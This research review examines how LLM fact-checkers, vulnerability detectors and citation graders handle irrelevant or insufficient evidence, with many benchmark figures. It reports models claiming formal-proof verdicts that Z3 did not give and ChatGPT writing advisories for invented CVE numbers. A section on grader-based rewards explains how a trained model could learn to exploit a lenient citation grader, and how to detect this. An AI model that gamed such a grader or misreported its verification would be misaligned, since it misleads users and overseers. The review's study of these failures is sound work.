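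Models given the strict definition often didn't apply it. Wang and colleagues used the annotators' guidelines as the prompt, with instructions to rely only on the premise. Their published error rates imply that the models gave decided verdicts on between 35% (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 73% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the neutral pairs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 64%.

They also had the models translate each pair into logical formulas for Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together. For gpt-oss-120b, decided verdicts on neutral pairs fell from 25% of the whole set to 8%. But "neutral" verdicts on pairs with a decided label rose from 8% to 25%, and accuracy fell from 66% to 60%. The translations often left out assumptions that Z3 needed.

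When the researchers asked the models to run the formulas themselves, all five sometimes reported an entailment or contradiction where Z3 returned "neutral". To a user, the verdict would appear to come from a formal proof when none existed.

Wang and colleagues propose showing a lawyer the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite verdict. For the clause on limited use, the checker would output "not mentioned" and prompt the lawyer to confirm whether the purpose of the disclosure is the one stated in the agreement. They haven't tested this, but it would let the lawyer decide how strict to be.

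## Does an unrelated vulnerability record change the verdict on a piece of code?

Some tools that search software for security flaws retrieve records of known flaws and show them to a language model alongside the code. A CVE record (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) describes one flaw in one product and has its own number, such as CVE-2013-4488. More than 300,000 of these records exist, according to *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2025). A CWE entry (Common Weakness Enumeration) describes a class of flaw, such as CWE-401, in which a program never releases memory it has finished using.

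The claim to check is "this code is vulnerable". A contract checker reads the contract that the claim is about, but a retrieved CVE record nearly always describes a different program. The record can still be useful. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CVE-2013-4488, a flaw in libgadu, a library that fetched a server's security certificate but never checked that it belonged to the right server. An attacker with any valid certificate could therefore impersonate that server. The paper's system turned the fix into a general rule and used it to find the same omission in another program, e2guardian.

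The record describes a flaw to look for, but the model has to examine the code to determine whether the flaw is there. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that retrieval by similarity doesn't guarantee that two pieces of code share a flaw. Two programs can open encrypted connections in almost the same way when only one of them omits a necessary check.

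"Off-topic" therefore needs a slightly different meaning here. An off-topic record describes a kind of flaw that has nothing to do with the code. An on-topic record describes a kind of flaw that the code could have, without showing that it does. In neither case is "not enough information" automatically the right verdict, because the checker still has the code. It should return whatever verdict it would have reached without the record, so the error to measure is a changed verdict. (Most tests in this field allow only "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" anyway.)

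### How Vul-RAG reaches a verdict

Vul-RAG is one of the most cited of these tools. In *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026) describe how the tool works and repeat its main experiment with models they could run themselves.

1. Before checking any code, a language model reads old CVEs and their fixes. For each one it writes down what the code did, what caused the flaw and how the fix removed it.
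2. When a new function arrives, the model summarizes its purpose and behavior. The system uses the code and the summaries to search for records of code that does similar things, and keeps up to three.
3. The model takes the records one at a time and answers two questions: does this code have the same cause, and does it already apply the same fix? If the cause is present and the fix is missing, Vul-RAG returns "vulnerable" and stops.
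4. If none of the records match, it returns "not vulnerable".

One false match is enough for a false alarm. If the model wrongly matched a safe function to 10% of unrelated records, checking it against three such records would produce a false alarm about 27% of the time, by the same formula as for retrieved passages.

Step 4 can cause the opposite error. If all three records are off-topic and the model correctly rejects each one, Vul-RAG returns "not vulnerable". That verdict is unfounded, because the model has ruled out only three flaws that the code was never likely to have.

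In the error analysis by Vul-RAG's creators, which Kaniewski and colleagues summarize without counts, missed flaws often came from irrelevant or vague records. False alarms often came from mismatched fixes, for example when a programmer had solved the problem differently from the fix in the record. Off-topic records may therefore hide real flaws more than they create false ones, at least in this design.

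### What the replication found

The test set has 586 pairs of functions from the Linux kernel. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its fixed version, and the main score is the share of pairs where the checker gets both right. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Both right | Same verdict on both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 62% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (distilled) | 29% | 56% | 15% |
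| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 28% | 62% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26% | 66% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 64% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |

*The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, so rounding could shift them by a point or two.*

The models are a little better than their scores suggest. Kaniewski and colleagues stress that the best score is only four points above chance, but most of these models got only about a tenth of the pairs backwards, calling the fixed version vulnerable and the vulnerable version safe. Random guessing would get a quarter backwards. The models mostly fail by giving both versions the same verdict.

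Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 26% in both the original study and the later one. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score fell from 30% to 22%, but it ran out of memory on 21 pairs. Larger models did not consistently score higher. The models are much less capable than the best current ones, and some may have seen the test functions in training because the dataset has been public since April 2024.

None of this shows how much damage irrelevant records did, because every function came with whatever the search returned.

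### Did the search find the right records, and did they help?

In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) tested the stages of such systems separately. They counted a record as relevant if it belonged to the same CWE class as the flaw in the code. Vul-RAG's first three records included a relevant one for 66% of 46 vulnerable kernel functions and 43% of 46 functions from PrimeVul, a broader collection. For another system, LLM4Vuln, the figure on PrimeVul functions was only 12%, largely because few of its records covered the classes in the test.

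Off-topic records are therefore common. In over half of the PrimeVul searches, all three of Vul-RAG's records were about some other class of flaw. The true share of off-topic records could be higher, since two flaws of the same class can have little in common. Some systems also always retrieve a record, even for clean code. The system in *VulTriage* (2026) has the model guess what might be wrong with the code, and if the model finds nothing wrong, the system still retrieves a generic vulnerability pattern.

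To see what perfect knowledge would do, the researchers built Vul-RAG's records from the test functions themselves, so that a description of each function's own flaw and fix was available. The average model then got both functions right in 51% of PrimeVul pairs. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 73%, and Llama 3.2 3B only 13%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 66%, compared with 22% when it used ordinary records. (The two runs don't appear to cover exactly the same functions.)

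This is strong evidence that the content of a record changes verdicts. It also shows that irrelevant records can't be the only problem, because the average model still failed on half the pairs when given a record that nearly gave the answer. The record that describes a flaw is also on-topic for the fixed version of the function, where the right verdict is "not vulnerable", so a model has to detect the fix as well as recognize the subject.

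The wording of the records matters too. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B got 36% of pairs right with kernel records it had written itself, compared with 23% with the original GPT-3.5 descriptions of the same CVEs.

None of the detection runs used deliberately random records or left the records out, so the closest test of irrelevant records was varying the size of the collection. As the collection grew from a quarter to three-quarters of its full size, the share of kernel pairs that the same model got right rose from 20% to 26%. With the full collection, it fell to 23%. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* suggests that near-duplicates or less relevant records may have crowded out better ones, or that more low-quality records reached the model. However, the drop was small, and the full collection also contained more relevant records.

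The usual summary score might also fail to show that a checker was ignoring the code. In the same study, GRACE, a system that retrieves one similar piece of code, had an F1 score of 67% with Llama 3.1 8B but got 0% of the pairs right, because it called nearly everything vulnerable.

### Wrong records and invented ones

Fayyazi and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong records, but they asked three open-weight models to explain 500 serious CVEs, not to judge code. The models received the correct description, a general text about what CVEs are, the description of another CVE, or nothing. The researchers then estimated how much of each answer came from the supplied text, the model's memory and the question. For one CVE, the estimates were 61%, 26% and 13%.

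With the larger models, this method could distinguish answers based on the correct description from those based on general text or nothing with over 95% accuracy. That figure excludes answers based on wrong descriptions, which the researchers discuss as a limitation. A model that faithfully repeats the wrong record will appear well grounded, because the score measures whether the model used the text, not whether the text described the right flaw. Records are easy to confuse because those with neighboring CVE numbers are often similar, according to *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026).

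In an older experiment, the model had no record to consult. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers and 100 invented ones and asked it to write a security advisory for each. One evaluator judged that a reader might believe the advisories for 96% of the real numbers and 97% of the invented ones. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether the invented numbers were real, it flagged none as fake.

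ChatGPT didn't do much better with the real numbers. 95% of the advisories it wrote for them were totally different from the official ones, so it was mostly making things up in both cases. The prompt also gave it little room to express doubt, because it required a product, a severity level and a publication date, and told the model to return nothing else. These results are useful history, but they don't show how often a current model would do the same, especially one that can look up the number.

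A correct verdict can also come with an irrelevant record. In an example from *VulReaD* (2026), a model called R2Vul correctly flagged a function with a memory leak, but its explanation named the wrong CWE class and mentioned an unrelated CVE. A test that scored only the verdict would count this as a success.

### False alarms from missing code

A checker can also raise a false alarm because it was given too little of the program. Li, Xu and colleagues describe a function that allocates memory through a helper called `erealloc` and then writes to it. GPT-4o was given only the function and flagged it on the grounds that the allocation might fail, leaving no memory to write to. But `erealloc` shuts the program down if the allocation fails, so the write never runs in that case. The warning was reasonable without the helper's code, and no vulnerability record would have shown whether it was correct.

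In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran five specialized language-model tools, two general coding agents and four traditional analyzers on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. Of 6,442 sampled warnings, 5,896 were false.

| Main cause of the false alarm | Language-model tools and agents (4,008 alarms) | Traditional analyzers (1,888 alarms) |
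|---|---|---|
| Mistook harmless code for a security-relevant operation | 75% | 38% |
| Didn't follow the data into other functions or files | 8% | 28% |
| Overlooked a safeguard or cleanup step | 9% | 10% |
| Other | 8% | 24% |

*Calculated from the published counts for each tool.*

The second row is the missing-context problem. In one case, Claude Code reported a memory leak because a function could return early without releasing memory. The calling function did the cleanup, but Claude Code didn't trace the code that far.

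The 8% for missing context is probably too low. Each alarm received one main cause, and the researchers checked for harmless code misread as dangerous before they considered missing context, so an alarm with both problems was counted as misread code. One older setup, the tool IRIS running on GPT-4, also produced nearly half of the alarms in the language-model column. Without that setup, missing context rises to 11% and misread code falls to 64%. OpenAI's Codex assigned most of the causes, and its labels were right in 88% of the 425 cases that people checked.

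The study has no results on irrelevant records because it left out retrieval-based tools such as Vul-RAG, which judge single functions rather than scan whole projects. The closest tool it included is KNighter, which uses a language model to turn past fixes into rules for an automatic scanner. With GPT-5.4, 258 of KNighter's 270 warnings were false, and 79% of those came from misreading harmless code. A rule learned from one flaw could easily flag code that only looks similar, but the study doesn't report how many warnings arose that way.

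### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies isolates the effect of an unrelated record on a verdict. A direct test could use the existing pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions and change only the record:

| Record supplied | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| None | The verdict from the code alone |
| Technical text of equal length, not about security | The effect of a longer prompt |
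| A random record from another CWE class | The effect of an off-topic record |
| A record of a different flaw in the same class | The effect of an on-topic record that doesn't describe this code |
| The record of the function's own flaw | The benefit of the right record |

The result to report is the number of verdicts that change from the first row, with changes to "vulnerable" and changes to "not vulnerable" counted separately. The first row needs at least two runs, because some verdicts will change by chance. Vul-RAG always answers "not vulnerable" when it has no records, so its baseline should come from asking the same model about the code directly.

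Researchers should run each condition twice, once with the function alone and once with the code of the functions it calls. If removing the record makes a false alarm disappear, the record contributed to it, and if adding the missing code does, the checker lacked context. Some alarms may disappear with either change, for example when an off-topic record leads the model to treat a helper function as possibly unsafe and the helper's code isn't in the prompt.

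The 586 kernel pairs would be enough to detect a moderate effect. If random records changed the verdict from "not vulnerable" to "vulnerable" on 8% of the fixed functions and in the other direction on 3%, there would be about 47 changes against 18. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

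## Do checkers of AI-written research reports test whether the source is relevant?

A language model that writes a research report chooses its own sources. Systems such as Perplexity and ChatGPT with web search look for pages, read them and put links after the claims. A second model can then open each link and grade the citation. Some developers use these grades as a reward in training, so the first model learns to produce whatever the grader accepts.

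Some of these graders test relevance, but as one score among others. In the pipeline below, an irrelevant page still goes on to the fact check.

### Working links, relevant pages, missing facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, start with a parser that pairs each sentence of a report with its link. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the parser also applies it to the preceding sentences that have none. The pipeline fetches the page and runs three tests:

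- **Link works:** the address returns readable content.
- **Relevant content:** a language model judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence. It sees only 5,000 characters of the page.
- **Fact check:** a language model judges whether the page supports the specific facts. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it, omits the point or leaves it uncertain, so "refuted" and NEI get the same score.

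The researchers used research questions from two public benchmarks to test 14 models, including these seven:

| Model that wrote the report | Link works | Relevant | Facts agree | Relevant page, facts not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 19–23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22–31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 34–41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32–52% |
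| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46–52% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 49–61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 44–69% |

Onweller and colleagues don't report how often a relevant page failed to support the claim, but the last column gives the limits implied by their scores. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations passed the relevance test and only 47.7% passed the fact check. If both percentages cover the same citations, at least 46.0% passed the relevance test but failed the fact check. The share can't exceed 52.3%, the total that failed the fact check. So about half of GPT-5.4's relevant pages failed to support the claim, and a grader that tested only relevance would have accepted them all.

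Longer searches seemed to make citations fail the fact check more often. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Relevance stayed above 92% for both models. The researchers report no counts for these runs. The 17% figure also comes from a single setting, and GPT-5.4 was still at 37% with 100 calls.

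Some of the failures are probably milder than "not supported" suggests. The parser may attach a link to sentences the writer never meant it to cover, and a page can support most but not all of a sentence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) separates partial from full support for medical claims that models had to back with word-for-word quotations. Full support ranged from 34% to 79% across models, but quotations that gave no support were rare. Typical faults included turning "should" into "must" and applying a finding about diabetic patients to all patients.

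### Eight graders on the same citations

The scores above also depend on the grader. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as graders. They generated one long report on 25 subjects and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. Some edits changed a date or reversed cause and effect, while others linked to a real page on the wrong topic. Each grader judged whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim for all 624 pairs of claim and citation, which makes 1,248 decisions per grader.

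In one pair, the claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum, but the linked calculus textbook defines it as an infinite one. The page is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

To get the correct labels, the researchers had six models answer first. A human reviewer then checked every answer and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. By these labels, 79.3% of the pages were relevant, but only 18.4% supported the claim.

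GPT-5-mini did best on relevance, with an F1 of 0.908 and a kappa of 0.636. It accepted 425 of the 495 relevant pages and 16 of the 129 irrelevant ones. Its precision was therefore 425/441, or 96%. Its recall, the share of relevant pages it accepted, was 425/495, or 86%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.908.

A grader that called every page relevant would have a precision of 79.3% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.885. Six of the eight models had a lower F1.

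Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5-mini matched the correct label on 86.2% of pairs. A grader that accepted the same number of pages at random would have matched on 62.1%, so

κ = (0.862 − 0.621) / (1 − 0.621) = 0.636.

A grader that accepts every citation gets a kappa of zero. Neither measure shows which kind of error a grader makes, but two other rates do. The false positive rate (FP) is the share of bad citations the grader accepts, and the false negative rate (FN) is the share of good ones it rejects.

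| Grader | Relevance F1 | Relevance κ | Relevance FP | Relevance FN | Support F1 | Support κ | Support FP | Support FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 12% | 14% | 0.710 | 0.649 | 5% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 23% | 15% | 0.671 | 0.580 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 6% | 22% | 0.750 | 0.701 | 3% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.851 | 0.523 | 5% | 25% | 0.649 | 0.590 | 2% | 47% |
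| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 8% | 29% | 0.724 | 0.653 | 10% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 5% | 30% | 0.670 | 0.615 | 2% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 9% | 39% | 0.708 | 0.632 | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 1% | 46% | 0.726 | 0.675 | 3% | 37% |

*The FP and FN rates, like GPT-5-mini's counts above, are worked back from the published F1, kappa and share of correct labels. They match the two rates that the researchers state in the text.*

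Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same F1 on support, but F1 doesn't show that they make different kinds of errors. Flash Lite accepted 49 of the 509 unsupported claims and rejected 22 of the 115 supported ones, while Sonnet accepted 13 unsupported claims and rejected 42 supported ones.

Most of the graders erred towards rejection. For relevance, the prompt may be partly responsible, because its criteria include both being on the same topic and providing "supporting information for the claims". A grader that marks the calculus textbook irrelevant because it contradicts the claim is arguably following instructions. Leung and colleagues identify this overlap between relevance and support as the most common source of disagreement. The relevance score is therefore partly a second support score, and it can't show how well these models would do on a test of relevance alone.

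The support scores also don't isolate cases where the source doesn't address the claim. Together, the eight graders caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type, but many of those errors contradict the page. About 60% of claims were edited, yet 82% of pairs lack support, so roughly a fifth of the pairs seem to have an unedited claim that the page never supported. These pairs are the closest to ordinary bad citations, but they aren't scored separately.

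The ranking is also uncertain. GPT-5-mini, which led on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which led on support, were among the six models that proposed the labels. On the decisions that the human settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Opus on support. The confidence intervals for support all overlap.

The earlier fact-check scores depend on how strict the grader was. If Onweller and colleagues' grader made errors at GPT-5-mini's rates, about 69% of GPT-5.4's citations should have passed, rather than the 47.7% that did. At GPT-5.4-mini's rates, about 50% should have passed. Error rates from a report full of planted mistakes may not carry over to ordinary reports, but the size of the difference is a reason to treat the scores as rough.

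### What would a reward based on these grades teach?

In the usual training method, the model writes several reports for the same question and learns to write more like the highest-scoring ones. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), citation quality makes up 0.2 of the total score, coverage of a list of expected points makes up half, and formatting and use of the search tool make up the rest. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues) also rewards a search agent for grounding its reasoning in cited sources.

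Suppose a developer gave a model one point for each citation that the grader accepts. With Flash Lite as the grader, supported claims would average 0.81 points and unsupported ones 0.10. With Sonnet, they would average 0.63 and 0.03. Flash Lite, the more lenient grader, would therefore give the model a slightly larger incentive to replace a bad citation with a good one (0.71 points against 0.60).

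The model's mix of errors may change during training. If the 10% of errors that Flash Lite accepts have something in common, training will make that kind of citation more frequent. The edits that the eight graders missed most often were partly true claims, understated figures and facts credited to the wrong person. A model trained on a lenient grader could learn to write claims like these and attach them to pages on the right subject, because they pass more often than crude errors do. If a strict grader gives no reward for over a third of good citations, the model may learn to cite less or to hedge. Leung and colleagues describe both risks but didn't train a model, so their study doesn't show how large either effect would be.

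One way to detect the first problem is to grade the same answers with both the training grader and a panel of three stronger models, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly tracks an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training grader passes and a stronger one rejects. A grader that is always slightly too generous would raise every score by a similar amount, but if the training grader's scores keep rising while the stronger grader's fall, the model is learning to exploit the training grader.

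*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) includes a penalty for irrelevant citations in its reward, because a model could otherwise get full credit for covering its claims by citing every page it retrieved. The penalty should discourage citing off-topic sources, but not on-topic sources that neither support nor contradict the claim.

A grader can also miss an error entirely. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of reports that differed only in one planted error, and counted a success when the original got a strictly higher score. When the error made a report unfaithful to its evidence, the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded 52% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 37%. Ties count as failures, so these scores can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing which report is correct. But if the scores were used to train a model, a tie wouldn't reward the correct report over the flawed one.

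### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Some AI agents run their own experiments and write papers about them, so the source for a number is a file the agent produced. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 211 reported results from such papers by hand. They traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six weren't in the files. For instance, one paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching entry recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds.

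The researchers compared two checkers. One was Claude Opus 5.5, which received the passage around the number, the three best-matching entries from the files and the labeling guide that the human annotators used. The other was a deterministic program with no language model. It looks for entries that round to the reported number, then scores how many words each entry's label shares with the text around the claim. These are the results on 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 94 of them traceable:

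| Checker | Accepted | Of those, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Deterministic program | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Both Opus and the program | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

Requiring the program and Opus to agree removed five of the program's six errors without losing any of its correct answers. It also removed 10 of Opus's 11 errors, but lost 40 of Opus's correct answers. The sample is small, and it overstates the share of traceable numbers the program accepts because the researchers deliberately included extra claims that it had accepted. In a typical paper, the share would be about a third.

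Of the 211 numbers checked, Opus accepted 19 of the 47 that were misattributed (40%) and none of the six that were missing. As with Verma's wrong pages, it had trouble when the source looked right. Its agreement with the human labels on whether a number was traceable was moderate (kappa 0.64), compared with 0.96 between the two annotators.

The program also uses decoys to guard against coincidental matches. For a reported value of 0.4583, it repeats the search with ten nearby values, from 0.4573 to 0.4593, keeping the surrounding text the same. It accepts the reported value only if that value's best match scores higher than every decoy's. A match is weak evidence for the reported value if a false value would match equally well, which is the idea behind the likelihood ratio.

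An eleventh decoy, which plays no part in that decision, measures how often the program accepts a number that is certainly wrong, and the rate was 1.4%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give no such rate for Opus because it saw only the top three entries for the real number and couldn't search the files itself. If they had changed the number in the claim but kept those entries, Opus could have rejected the claim just by noticing that the digits differed. A fair test would repeat the search for each decoy and show Opus the new results.

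The word-matching score, in effect a crude relevance test, contributed most to reducing misattribution. Adding it raised precision from 77% to 92% on the 211 labeled numbers. The decoy test didn't raise precision further, but it cut the share of decoys accepted from 19% to 1.3% in a larger sample.

In the final test sample, annotators traced 19 of the 31 numbers that the program had declined to accept, so its refusals should be read as "not enough information" rather than as refutations.

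## Why do checkers rule without first testing relevance?

The program that traced numbers to an agent's files could reject many of the wrong matches because it included a crude relevance test. Most language-model checkers have no such step, so only the verdict can show that a source is off-topic. Earlier sections covered two reasons why it may not: labelers' habit of assuming that both texts describe the same events, and the model's memory of the answer. Researchers have also blamed the NEI examples in training data, words shared by the claim and the passage, a reluctance to choose neutral labels, and the design of the prompt.

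### What does a checker learn from its NEI examples?

Someone building a fact-checking dataset can pair a true or false claim with the passage that settles it. An NEI claim has no such passage, so the builder has to pair it with something else, such as a stock phrase like "no evidence found", a random passage, a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it, or text from the right paper that doesn't settle the point. A model can learn to recognize each kind by a different clue.

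To measure this, Qiu and colleagues made five versions of SciFact, the dataset of scientific claims. They kept the supported and refuted pairs comparable and changed only the evidence in the NEI pairs. They then trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on each version and tested it on all five. These are the F1 scores on the NEI label for four of the versions:

| NEI evidence in training | Tested on stock phrases | Tested on random passages | Tested on near misses | Tested on other text from the cited paper |
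|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random passages | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near misses | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Other text from the cited paper | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The model trained on stock phrases never labeled a random passage as uninformative. When trained on random passages, it was nearly perfect on off-topic sources but poor on sources about the right subject, much like the checkers in earlier sections.

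Mislabeled test pairs can't explain these failures. Two annotators reviewed 250 of the harder pairs and found that 10.8% were mislabeled as NEI (not enough information), because the evidence supported or refuted the claim. On 54 test pairs they had confirmed as NEI, the model trained on stock phrases still got none right and gave NEI an average probability of 1.3%. Training on a mixture of all five kinds raised the share it got right to 91.5%.

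A larger model can learn the same fault. With prompting alone, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 96.3% of the 54 pairs. After the researchers fine-tuned it on stock phrases, it recognized 1.1%. After fine-tuning on all five kinds, it recognized 85.6%, still fewer than with prompting alone, but it no longer overused NEI and gave each of the three verdicts almost exactly as often as it should.

The small checkers may have learned a very crude rule. In the fifth version of the dataset, the NEI text came from predictable positions in a paper and was short. The published averages imply about 22 tokens (roughly, words) per pair, against about 265 for pairs with decided labels. DeBERTa trained on this version missed all 54 confirmed pairs, whose evidence is mostly long, but recognized all 114 pairs in another test where the insufficient text averaged 24 tokens. Two similar models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also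 recognized all 114, but when given the evidence that settles those claims, they chose the right verdict less than 1% of the time. They had most likely learned to answer NEI to anything short.

Because Qiu and colleagues changed only the NEI evidence, their experiment shows that badly chosen examples can cause over-assertion. It is much weaker evidence about models used without fine-tuning. The prompted Qwen model didn't have this fault until the researchers fine-tuned it, and the NEI examples, if any, in a general-purpose model's training data are usually unknown.

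### Do shared words pass for support?

DeBERTa's training on random passages failed to prepare it for harder evidence, meaning near misses and other text from the cited paper. The model had probably learned to answer NEI when a passage shared few words with the claim. Random passages shared 1.3 words with their claims on average, while the harder evidence shared 6.2. Length can't explain the failure, because the random passages averaged 182 tokens and the harder evidence 217. On the 54 confirmed pairs with harder evidence, the model answered "supported" 57% of the time, "refuted" 21% and NEI 22%. It probably treated many shared words as a reason to rule, usually in the claim's favor. The legal checkers that accepted the wrong page of the right case may have made a similar mistake.

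Harder passages can contain part of the evidence as well as shared words. Annotators classed 31 of the 195 confirmed examples as partial evidence, 102 as near misses and 62 as sharing only a broad topic. A model could read a partial passage correctly and still overestimate how much it establishes. Qiu and colleagues had only 54 test pairs, too few to compare error rates across these groups.

*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) lists topical overlap among several shortcuts that lead to a "supported" verdict without proper support. In one example, the verdict matches the correct label, but the text the checker cites gives a different date from the one in the claim. Another shortcut is to combine details from documents about different events.

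One study prompted three small open models for a verdict on each claim and the text behind it. A separate natural language inference (NLI) model then tested whether the cited text entailed the claim. On a set of claims about events, Llama 3.1 8B was 67.4% accurate, but the NLI model judged that the cited text entailed the claim for only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts.

The NLI model is too strict for that number to be taken literally. FEVER and SciFact have human labels, and by those labels 88% of the models' 1,667 "supported" verdicts were correct. The NLI model's published error rates imply that it would pass only about 52% of the same verdicts. Most of the apparent gap on these two datasets therefore comes from the NLI model's strictness. The true gap could be larger on the set of events, where the checker reads several retrieved documents instead of one well-chosen sentence, but there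 are no comparable human labels to confirm this.

Dey and Collomosse also don't report how many unsupported verdicts came from topical overlap. Their description of the shortcut is useful, but the comparison between random and harder passages is better evidence that overlap causes errors.

### Are models reluctant to choose a neutral label?

A checker might detect that the evidence doesn't settle a claim and still give a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested how often models do this when the instructions offer two neutral labels, "not enough information" and "conflicting" (for evidence that both supports and refutes a claim).

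Four 2026 models judged 285 AVeriTeC claims using the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected. The correct label was "conflicting" for 150 claims and NEI for 35. Xu also used 250 claims from VitaminC, making the conflicting cases by joining a supporting passage to a refuting one. The table shows how often each model returned "supported" or "refuted" when a neutral label was correct:

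| Model | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, NEI | VitaminC, conflicting | VitaminC, NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% | 36% | 48% |

*Some of the NEI rates are worked back from published differences.*

The NEI columns show false verdict rates. These rates are imprecise because they come from only 35 and 50 claims (the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra's 9% runs from 3% to 22%). Still, current models clearly rule on insufficient evidence even when a neutral label is available.

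These rates don't establish why. Xu mentions an explanation from Kalai and colleagues, who argue that common scoring rules reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. The argument needs adjusting for fact-checking, where NEI earns credit when it is correct. Let s be the probability that the correct label is NEI, and t the probability that the checker's best guess is right if the correct label is a decided one. Answering NEI then gives the higher expected accuracy only if

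s > (1 − s)t, or equivalently s > t / (1 + t).

Excluding conflicting claims, AVeriTeC's development set has 305 refuted claims, 122 supported and 35 NEI. A checker that always guessed "refuted" would have a t of 0.71, so it should answer NEI only when s is above 42%. Since just 8% of these claims are NEI, the checker would need strong signs that the evidence is insufficient to reach that threshold. A developer who tuned a checker for accuracy on this set would therefore have little reason to make it abstain. A benchmark could discourage NEI in this way, but nobody outside the companies can observe whether such incentives shaped these four models.

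Some of the verdicts that Xu counts as errors may also be defensible. For example, an earlier panel of three models answered "refuted" to the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, while the official label is "conflicting". The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. Two reviewers began an independent check of the labels and agreed on only 10 of the first 20 claims. One reviewer would have kept a "conflicting" verdict for three claims and the other for two, with none in common. Xu didn't complete the review, and the NEI labels had no separate check.

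Research on question answering has found something similar. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarizes *Sufficient Context* as finding that large models tend to answer when the retrieved text isn't enough, whereas small ones abstain or make mistakes even when the text is enough. The 2026 paper also cites other work in which strong models abstained unreliably on reasoning questions.

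These results may not transfer directly to checking. Abstaining should be easier for a checker, because NEI is one of its permitted answers, whereas a model that declines to answer a question fails to give the user what they asked for. On the other hand, the claim already suggests an answer, and a guess between two verdicts is right far more often than a guess at a name or a date. Size also had the opposite effect on the two Qwen judges that read packets stripped of their deciding evidence, as the larger model ruled less often.

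The closest evidence from fact-checking is the second AVeriTeC shared task, a public competition. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, no system scored above 0.1 on the NEI and "conflicting" classes. These low scores don't measure reluctance alone, because those labels are rare in the dataset. If the competition scored retrieved evidence along with verdicts, as Xu says the first one did, systems could also have lost points for their evidence.

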